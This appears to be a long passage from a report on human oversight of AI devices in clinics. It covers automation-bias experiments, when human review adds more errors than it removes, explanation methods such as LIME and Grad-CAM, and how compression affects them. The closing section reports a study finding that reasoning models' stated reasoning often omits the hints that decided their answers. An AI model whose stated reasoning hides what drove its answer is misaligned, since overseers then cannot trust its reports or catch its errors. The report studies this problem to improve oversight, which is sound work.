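Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. At the start they did worse than the AI, which was right nine times out of ten. Once the AI began to fail, they did better than it did, so they were rejecting some of its wrong recommendations. But they did worse than the second group did before seeing the AI, so people were also giving up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations. Tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy, because the second group's unaided answers showed no significant decline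 across the blocks.

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants, three from each group, reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. The other 30 reported no change, even though they had just received ten wrong recommendations in a row.

Deciding first did not help overall. In the final block, the group that decided first scored 52.1 per cent, against 64.6 per cent for the group that saw the AI first. That gap may be partly due to chance. A 95 per cent interval calculated from the published spreads and group sizes runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The result is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but fairly strong evidence that it gave no large protection under these conditions.

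People in the group that decided first became less confident in their own unaided answers, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these people may have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign of their own mistake, because they had heard that it was 96 per cent accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because trust in the AI also fell by a similar amount on a five-point scale, though somewhat later.

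The experiment differs from clinical work in several ways. Participants had no patient to examine, the blocks always came in the same order, and the AI failed faster and more completely than it would with most real faults. Some of these differences probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. All 40 cases came in one session, whereas a nurse who uses a device a few times a day would meet ten successive errors over several days, with other work in between. The last block also combined wrong recommendations with mismatched traces, so their effects can't be separated.

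### Mammograms and knee scans

The system in the heart-sound trial was breaking down. Other experiments measure how people respond when a system they have reason to trust occasionally gives wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of images when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

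Experience therefore reduced the bias, but much of it remained. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI was simulated, so the study shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an algorithm. A smaller study found more protection from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms. The false marks reduced the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. The person beside an edge device is often not a specialist, so may lack this protection.

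In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had forty clinicians look for anterior cruciate ligament ruptures on 200 knee MRI scans, once with a working AI system and once without it, two weeks apart. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one 833 times when the AI's diagnosis was correct. But in 132 of the 290 mistakes that remained (45.5 per cent), the AI's diagnosis was wrong and the clinician had answered correctly without it. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency over two weeks.

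The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. An organisation therefore can't find out by asking its overseers whether they have automation bias.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping their own wrong answer when the AI is right. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that looks for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound examinations, half of which showed severe disease, and missed or misclassified about a fifth of the severe cases. They then read the examinations again with the AI, which had given every severe case a high probability of being severe, and their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of the errors, with or without the AI, involved a form of the disease in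 which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming than it should.

The heart-sound trial had a similar result. In the first block, the AI was right on nine recordings in ten, but participants averaged 81.5 per cent accuracy. They must have rejected almost 10 per cent of the AI's correct recommendations if they always missed its one error, and about 21 per cent if they always caught it.

Some users avoid the device altogether. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a large trial in British general practice. Introducing an AI stethoscope did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses across all patients, mainly because many doctors did not use it consistently. Doctors who used it as intended made diagnoses faster and more often, though doctors who choose to use a new tool may differ from their colleagues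 in other ways.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A calculation shows when these two failures cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose a device makes N decisions and a share e of them are wrong. A reviewer catches and correctly repairs a share h of the wrong ones, which removes N × e × h errors. The same reviewer overrides a share f of the correct ones, which adds N × (1 − e) × f errors. If every error costs the same, review helps only if

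h × e > f × (1 − e)

In the clinic, 40 of 1,000 monthly decisions are wrong. If the nurse catches 60 per cent of them, she removes 24 errors. If she also overrides 3 per cent of the 960 correct results, she adds about 29. The clinic ends up with about 45 wrong results instead of 40, even though she catches most of the device's errors. To avoid increasing the total, she would have to override no more than 2.5 per cent of correct results. That limit falls as the device improves. If the manufacturer halved the error rate, it would be about 1.2 per cent.

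The experiments above provide enough data to apply the condition to real reviewers. The table uses each AI's output as the starting point and gives values of h and f calculated from the published results.

| Reviewers | System error rate e | Errors caught h | False override rate f | Errors removed per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in the clinic example | 4% | 60% | 3% | 24 | 29 |
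| Clinicians reading knee MRI, Wang and colleagues | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 61 | 6 |
| Very experienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 137 | 124 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 59 | 142 |

The knee clinicians easily pass the test, so human review of a fairly accurate system can work. They caught two-thirds of its errors, but they passed mainly because they hardly ever rejected a correct diagnosis. The very experienced radiologists barely pass, and only because the researchers made 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong. If the system's error rate were 4 per cent and h and f stayed the same, the radiologists would remove about 18 errors per 1,000 suggestions and add about 170. This is only an illustration, because h and f would probably change if errors were rarer.

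Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumption that uncaught errors and false overrides are equally harmful. In the clinic example, review becomes worthwhile once an uncaught error does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false override. That could easily be true if most of the nurse's false overrides send healthy people for a second test, while most of the errors she catches would have left disease untreated. If she mostly overrides correct positive results, review does more harm than good. A clinic therefore needs to know how many overrides change a positive result to negative and how many do the reverse.

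The condition also assumes that catching an error means correcting it. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no result leaves only the right answer, but a pump wearer who correctly doubts a dose may still choose another wrong dose. An error that the specialist finds a month later counts as removed only if the patient can still benefit from the correction.

Finally, h and f tend to rise and fall together. A nurse who becomes more suspicious of the device will catch more errors but reject more correct results. If her catch rate rose from 60 to 80 per cent and her false override rate from 3 to 6 per cent, she would remove another 32 errors but add another 58. To improve the balance, she has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or review cases where errors are more common.

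### Evidence from many experiments

One study's failure to break even might be due to its design. To find the general pattern, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the nurse does.

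Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. But the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks in which people chose between set options, which is what most device overseers do.

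The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one pair of experiments, for example, the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone reached 81 per cent on the birds, and the combination reached 90 per cent. On the reviews, people alone reached 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent, which was below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

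Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

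Neither analysis directly measures occasional oversight, because most participants were doing a task with advice and few were watching a deployed system for rare faults. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one clinic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises empirical research on oversight more broadly for relying largely on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Still, the findings are discouraging for the usual edge deployment, in which an organisation installs a device because it outperforms the people on site and then asks those people to correct it.

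### Training, warnings and deciding first

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but the evidence for them is discouraging. Before their test, Wang and colleagues told clinicians not to rely completely on the AI, especially when its stated confidence was low, and the screen used colour to show that confidence. The clinicians were still misled most often in a range where the confidence was only 25 per cent. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A general warning also gives people a reason to doubt every output, which may raise f as well as h, but doesn't help them tell which outputs are wrong.

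Training could in principle provide that help. The knee clinicians saw examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses beforehand, but the study had no untrained group, so the effect of the examples is unknown. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases known to be wrong. This makes particular sense for occasional overseers, who see few errors and seldom find out about them. A training session with twenty known-wrong results would show the nurse as many errors as half a month of ordinary work, and would also give the correct answers.

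Continuing feedback may matter more than a single course. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most of the experiments never told participants whether they had been right. Joint performance was somewhat better in the experiments that did, but this evidence is tentative because the experiments also differed in other ways. Such feedback may also affect whether explanations reduce over-reliance. The clinic could send confirmed diagnoses back to the nurse at each sync window so that she can learn which of her overrides were mistakes.

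Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion had the best early support. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked about 200 online participants to lower a meal's carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient. Some immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation. Others used designs that made them think first, including one in which they chose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion. Participants who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often, but they liked the designs less.

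Schlicker and colleagues found no such benefit with heart sounds. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because their conditions differed. Buçinca and colleagues tested lay people on a system of constant accuracy and compared the technique with showing an explanation immediately. The 2026 trial tested clinicians and students on a system whose accuracy collapsed after a strong claim had been made about it. The 2026 conditions are closer to those in which a clinic would most need protection, so a manufacturer should not rely on having users decide first as its main safeguard.

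The technique may still be useful for detecting AI failures. In the trial's final block, every AI recommendation was wrong, and more than half of the unaided answers were correct and therefore contradicted the AI. Most participants did not notice the failure, but software could have raised an alarm by comparing their first answers with the recommendations. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people form their own view may also help preserve their skills. However, the method takes extra time with each patient and is of little use to someone who cannot judge the case unaided, such as a pump wearer trying to calculate the next dose.

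Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In a simulation based on the same test results, Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented 41.7 per cent of the misleading events and lost 3.2 per cent of the helpful ones. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6 per cent. They did not try this approach with clinicians.

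Asking people to check harder is unlikely to be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected its outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though their success in finding defects varied widely. Checking software is very different from checking heart sounds, but the result is a reason to distrust a log that records only that a person opened and approved a case. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* maps earlier reviews and finds that they mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well the remedies work.

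### Do oversight policies legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do more harm than having no policy. The evidence does not support their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, yet the requirement reassures the public and lawmakers. Green concludes, in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government." An agency can adopt a poor tool because a person will check it, then blame that person when the tool causes harm.

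This could happen at the clinic without any bad faith. A manager might refuse to buy a device that gives 40 patients a wrong result every month, then accept it because a nurse reviews each result. With the catch and override rates assumed above, about 45 results a month would still be wrong after her review. Her review would have justified the purchase without making patients safer, and she would be the obvious person to blame for the errors.

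Wilson and colleagues call the practice humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They see the GDPR as a legal incentive for it, because the regulation's protections for automated decisions may not apply once a person takes part. The SCHUFA ruling weakens that incentive.

One reply to Green is that bad design causes these failures and better design can prevent them. According to *Beyond Automation*, a clinician needs enough time and independence to challenge the system, as well as the competence and authority that Article 26 requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system must not damage the overseer's career, as it might where managers judge staff by how many cases they process. The knee MRI results support this reply to some extent, since skilled clinicians with the full scan and the patient's history improved greatly on the AI's results. So does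 the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although that analysis cannot show that the division caused the improvement.

Another reply is that oversight has value even when it does not improve accuracy. A patient may want a decision from someone who can hear an objection and take responsibility for the result. People on site can also keep a service running when the device fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for human control, neither of which concerns error rates. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

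This second reply supports only real oversight. A manager who can't understand or change the system fails the tracing condition, even if the organisation chart lists them as its overseer. Having someone answerable is valuable, but it doesn't justify counting that person as protection against errors. If a clinic keeps the nurse in the process so that patients have someone to question, it should assess the device's safety as though she caught no errors until it has measured what she catches.

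The reply about design is stronger, but it leaves much of Green's argument unanswered. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it. He does not claim that people can never oversee algorithms. The conditions that defenders of oversight list for doing it well describe what such evidence would need to show, and most of them have not been tested on the devices in question. For a manufacturer or a clinic, the question is whether it has measured h and f with its own users, on its own device, at the device's actual error rate.

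## What the user must be able to understand

A reviewer can improve on a device's decisions only if they can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones, which depends on both the reviewer's skill and what the device shows. Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a system gave an output, relative to what their task requires. A nurse deciding whether to repeat an image needs to understand far less than an engineer tracing a fault in the model. Article 14 of the AI Act does not specify how much understanding is enough.

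### Six questions for an occasional overseer

Someone who checks in only occasionally needs to learn several things before they can judge a result. The table shows how the clinic's screening device could give this information to the nurse while the patient is present and to the specialist during the monthly sync window.

| Question | What the nurse's screen can show | What the specialist's records can show |
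|---|---|---|
| What did the device decide? | The result in plain words, with "image too poor to judge" clearly separate from "negative" | The result, and what the nurse did with it |
| On what evidence? | The image, with the area that influenced the result marked | The original image with and without the marking |
| How sure is it? | How many results in 100 at this confidence turn out right | The same figure, next to the accuracy that later diagnoses confirm |
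| Is this case within its limits? | A warning that the image is too dark or the patient outside the tested age range | The number of such warnings and which patients they concern |
| What has changed since I last looked? | The model version, the last sync and any recent repair | Changes in the share of positive results, the patients and the hardware |
| What can I do? | Repeat the image, reject the result, refer the patient or stop using the device | Recall a patient, report a fault or ask for the model's withdrawal |

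Most research on explainable AI concerns the question about evidence, but several of the other questions need only good records and clear wording. The question about limits is harder to answer. The device can compare an image's brightness with the range the manufacturer tested, but may not recognise a disease missing from its training data.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on design workshops held to find out what overseers want. The 12 participants had experience of grading university work in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had already graded, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and concluded that they could not check everything. One participant said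 that the layout had drawn them back into old grading habits.

The participants then designed the screens they wanted. They asked for confidence scores, highlighting of the decisive parts of an answer, information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and ways to sort and group the cases. One wanted to start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it would encourage people to grade everything again. For the clinic's specialist, a list of 1,000 records with 1,000 accept buttons would have the same effect. But without the button, the log needs another way to show which records the specialist checked and which they skipped.

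The researchers recorded preferences in the workshops but did not test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors. Some of the requests could make oversight worse. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. A friendly character may raise people's trust in the system without improving its outputs.

### Readable models and attributions

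A model is inherently interpretable if a person can follow its calculation from input to output. Developers build such a model by restricting its form during training, for example to a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds a few points for each risk factor. An industrial controller might stop a motor when vibration stays above 7 millimetres per second for three seconds. The plant engineer can check that limit against the manual and the reading against a handheld meter, and the device needs no extra computing to explain the decision. However, because the rule is so clear, the engineer can overlook a bad input, such as a false reading from a loose sensor.

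Larger models, such as the neural networks that classify images, perform millions of calculations that nobody can follow. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output, usually shown as a heat map over the image. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) describes two common methods.

LIME explains a model's output without examining the model's internal workings. It makes many slightly altered copies of the image, for example with some patches hidden, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the patches that remain visible, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The patches with the largest coefficients in this formula mattered most to the model's output.

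Grad-CAM makes its heat map from an image network's internal feature maps, which are coarse grids produced near the end of the network's calculation that show where it has detected particular patterns. For each feature map, the software calculates how strongly the score for the chosen answer would respond to a change at each position, then averages the results to get the map's weight. It adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero to produce the heat map.

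Attribution can reveal that a model relied on something irrelevant. If the heat map highlights a smear on the lens, the nurse has a good reason to clean the lens and repeat the image. But the map shows only which parts of the image influenced the result. If the device uses the right area but produces the wrong result, the heat map will look just as reassuring as it does for a correct one.

The map may also be wrong about what the model used. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which means reflecting what produced the output. Researchers test faithfulness by deletion, in which they cover the highest-scoring areas first and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. In the reverse test, insertion, they start with a blurred image and restore the same areas. If confidence barely changes, the map has marked areas that made little difference to the model.

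### Past cases, counterfactuals and citations

A device can also show similar past cases. The model turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, and the software finds the stored cases whose numbers are closest. The nurse can compare the images and see what those patients turned out to have. The comparison misleads if the model counts two images as similar because the camera lighting was the same, or if the collection has few patients like the one in front of her. The search takes little computing, and the numbers for a thousand cases fit in 128 kilobytes if each case has 128 one-byte numbers. The images need much more space, and storing them on the device may conflict with patients' privacy.

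A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. An insulin pump could report that it would have given no extra dose if the glucose reading had been 0.7 units lower. A wearer who knows that the sensor often reads one unit too high would have reason to doubt the dose. The software finds such changes by trying altered inputs, so the method suits devices with a few named measurements better than cameras. Several different changes may reverse the same decision, and showing only one hides the others. A counterfactual also describes how the model behaves, and the model may not represent the wearer's body accurately.

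Devices that generate text can cite source passages. An assistant for plant engineers might search the manuals in its memory, give the best matches to the language model, and display them beside the answer. The engineer can then check the advice by reading two or three sentences. But a genuine passage may concern another version of the machine, or support only part of the answer. On a device that rarely synchronises, the manual itself may be out of date.

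### Confidence the user can rely on

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A neural network's confidence score looks like a probability, but it is often badly calibrated even when the network is accurate. To correct it, developers test the network on cases with known answers that it did not train on, measure how often it is right at each level of raw confidence, and fit a curve that converts raw confidence to measured accuracy. The device stores this curve as a small lookup table.

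Suppose the clinic's device gives 900 results a month at 98 per cent confidence and 100 at 78 per cent. If it is well calibrated, about 18 of the high-confidence results and 22 of the low-confidence results are wrong. If the nurse reviewed only the 100 low-confidence results, still catching 60 per cent of errors and overriding 3 per cent of correct results, she would remove about 13 errors and add about two. The 18 errors among the high-confidence results would go unreviewed. The device can also use its confidence score to determine when to call for a person.

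A calibration curve can become wrong if the patients, lamp or lens change after developers fit it. Compressing the model can also change its confidence scores. In an example from Rabbi and colleagues, a network's confidence on one picture of a bicycle fell from 92 to 54 per cent after compression. Developers should therefore calibrate the version of the model they install, on the hardware that will run it.

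### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. An explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong about a complex model, because one that always matched the model could replace it. The user cannot tell when the explanation is wrong. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretability reduces accuracy, particularly where the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements.

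Those who favour explaining complex models afterwards can reply that many devices work from data such as images or heart sounds, in which a single pixel or a fraction of a second means nothing on its own. Neural networks are good at finding patterns across thousands of these data points. Even an incomplete explanation may still reveal a problem such as a dirty lens, and developers can use deletion tests to measure how faithful their explanations are to the model.

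The disagreement depends largely on whether a readable model can be as accurate as a complex one on the device's own data, which a manufacturer can find out by building both. Rudin's case for readable models is strong for a motor controller that reads temperature and vibration, where a readable model also saves memory, but weaker for a camera. Some devices can combine the two approaches, using a network to measure features such as the number and size of lesions and a scorecard to turn those measurements into a result. The specialist can then check the measurements and the arithmetic separately, but cannot see how the network made the measurements.

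### What an explanation costs on the device

LIME takes a lot of time and energy because it runs the model again for every altered copy. If a device needs 40 milliseconds for one run, an explanation based on 500 runs takes 20 seconds and uses about as much energy as producing 500 results. The nurse could wait that long for a doubtful case, but a driver could not. With 50 runs, the explanation would take two seconds, but it would rest on a tenth of the evidence and vary more between attempts.

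Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM need far fewer passes. The device has already run the model forwards to get the result, so it only has to calculate backwards to the last feature maps. Even a full backward pass usually takes only about twice as long as a forward one, or 80 milliseconds here. But the device must keep intermediate values in memory, and much of the software that runs models on small chips can only run forward passes.

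Changing when the device generates explanations could avoid some of these limits. The device could explain only the results that the nurse questions. It could also generate explanations for the specialist overnight, since 1,000 explanations a month at 20 seconds each take about five and a half hours in total. Alternatively, a central server could receive the image and explain the result, but this works only if the server explains the same model that the device uses.

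### Explaining the model that made the decision

An explanation generated on a server would often come from a different model than the one on the device, because developers usually compress a model before installing it on a small device. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32, and pruning removes connections or whole parts that seem to matter little. If the server runs the full model, its explanation describes a calculation that the device did not perform.

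Rabbi and colleagues measured how quantization changes a model's explanations. They trained five image networks to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, compressed them, and compared the explanations before and after. The table gives the average correlation between the explanation maps of the full model and its 8-bit version, where 1 means the two maps rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated.

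| Network | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The two smallest networks have the worst agreement, and they are also the most likely choices for a small device. Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 where interpretability matters, but it is several times larger.

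The full and compressed models' Grad-CAM maps agreed least where agreement mattered most, on images that the full model classified correctly and the compressed one got wrong. The average correlation between the maps on these images was negative for every network. A server running the full model would therefore explain a correct answer that the device did not give, using evidence that the device did not rely on.

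The compressed models' own explanations were much better. In the deletion and insertion tests, they were about as faithful as the full models' explanations. The clinic could therefore compute explanations on the device, or keep an exact copy of the compressed model on the server and update both together.

The evidence is limited because the study covered only two simple tasks and included no table of the models' accuracy. LIME also alters images at random, so two explanations of the same model can differ. Part of the low agreement for the smaller networks may come from that randomness.

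The evidence on how pruning affects explanations is mixed. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) warned that compression significantly changes attributions, and gave the example of a wearable health monitor that reassures its user with a wrong explanation. It proposed training the compressed network to reproduce the full network's attribution maps. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which examines AI for vehicles, found that most kinds of pruning made gradient explanations more faithful. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reported a similar benefit from moderate pruning of ResNet18.

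The method and amount of pruning may explain much of this disagreement. In medical imaging, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that removing the smallest weights left explanations faithful at first, but faithfulness collapsed once a large share was gone. Random pruning destroyed faithfulness almost immediately, while methods that used gradients to choose what to remove preserved it best. For language models, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that pruning could make the faithfulness of attributions fluctuate much more than accuracy did. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that explanations are still faithful because the compressed model is still accurate, and has to test them on that model.

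### Whether explanations improve reliance

Even a faithful explanation helps oversight only if it leads people to accept more of the right outputs or reject more of the wrong ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested this by having people estimate house prices with the help of a model, varying how many features the model used and whether participants could see its workings. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. This is a problem for Rudin's position, since a model that people can read does not automatically help them catch its errors.

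*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually much better than the participants. An explanation could therefore improve their results just by persuading them to defer to the AI. In one house-price task, for example, people were wrong by $331,000 on average when working alone and by $232,000 with the model, but the model alone was wrong by only $200,000.

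Studies with 1,626 people deliberately used tasks on which people and AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they were right 89 per cent of the time when participants saw no explanation, and 88 per cent when the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks, even when a human expert had written them.

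In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the average combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful recommendations, but did not significantly raise their accuracy.

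Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations written by an expert, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. An interface that overseers ask for or enjoy may not help them find errors.

A persuasive explanation can even make oversight look better while weakening it. Suppose heat maps make the nurse more trusting, so that she catches 50 per cent of the device's errors instead of 60 and overrides 2 per cent of its correct results instead of 3. She now removes 20 errors a month and adds about 19. The clinic's wrong results fall from about 45 a month to 39 because she overrides fewer correct results, but four more of the device's errors reach patients. If the device later deteriorates,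 she will also be less likely to catch the new errors.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason for these disappointing results. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, and if following the explanation is as much work as doing the task, they may accept the answer unchecked. If so, explanations should help when they make checking much easier.

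In one study, participants had to choose which of four maze exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Seeing the path made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes but not in the smallest, which they could easily solve themselves. The result for medium mazes also pointed towards a reduction but was inconclusive.

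Giving people the same path through the maze as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than giving no explanation, because they had to trace the directions onto the maze. In a small follow-up with 15 people, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. People also followed fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

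These results support the idea that the effort of checking matters, but mazes make checking unusually easy. A highlighted path with no gaps proves that the exit is right, and a path through a wall exposes the mistake. Few explanations on real devices provide such proof. The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study took about a minute to answer, and the explanations were no more than two sentences long. Participants could read them quickly but still had to work through the question to decide whether the argument held.

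To be useful, an explanation plausibly has to make checking the output easier than redoing the task. It also has to look different when the output is wrong, in a way the user can recognise. A cited passage can meet this second condition, as can a vibration reading that an engineer can measure again. A heat map often fails it. A specialist who can read an image in about 20 seconds saves little time by also studying a map. A nurse who cannot read the image has only the map as evidence, and she cannot judge whether the marked area is diseased. She benefits more from something she can verify, such as a warning that the image is blurred.

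### A language model's stated reasons

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which makes them attractive for devices whose users have little technical training. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

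In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the model's errors.

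The figures support the second half of that conclusion only in comparison with the list. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30.4 per cent of the time. Those who saw a plain diagnosis followed wrong advice at almost the same rate, 25.0 or 30.6 per cent depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion 63 to 80 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the model erred on only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

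The model itself was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80 per cent of cases) than with the plain diagnosis (75 per cent) or the first item on the list (65 per cent). The advantage of reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but reasoning had no significant effect in cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from better answers. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

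The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasons were sound. When the diagnosis was correct, they followed it 91 per cent of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94 per cent if it contained errors. Every wrong diagnosis in this format came with faulty reasoning, so there was always an error for a careful reader to find, though it was much harder to see than a path through a wall.

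The experiment did not test whether stated reasons are faithful. A language model generates its explanation as text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the calculation behind the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The hints were artificial and newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what decided its answer.

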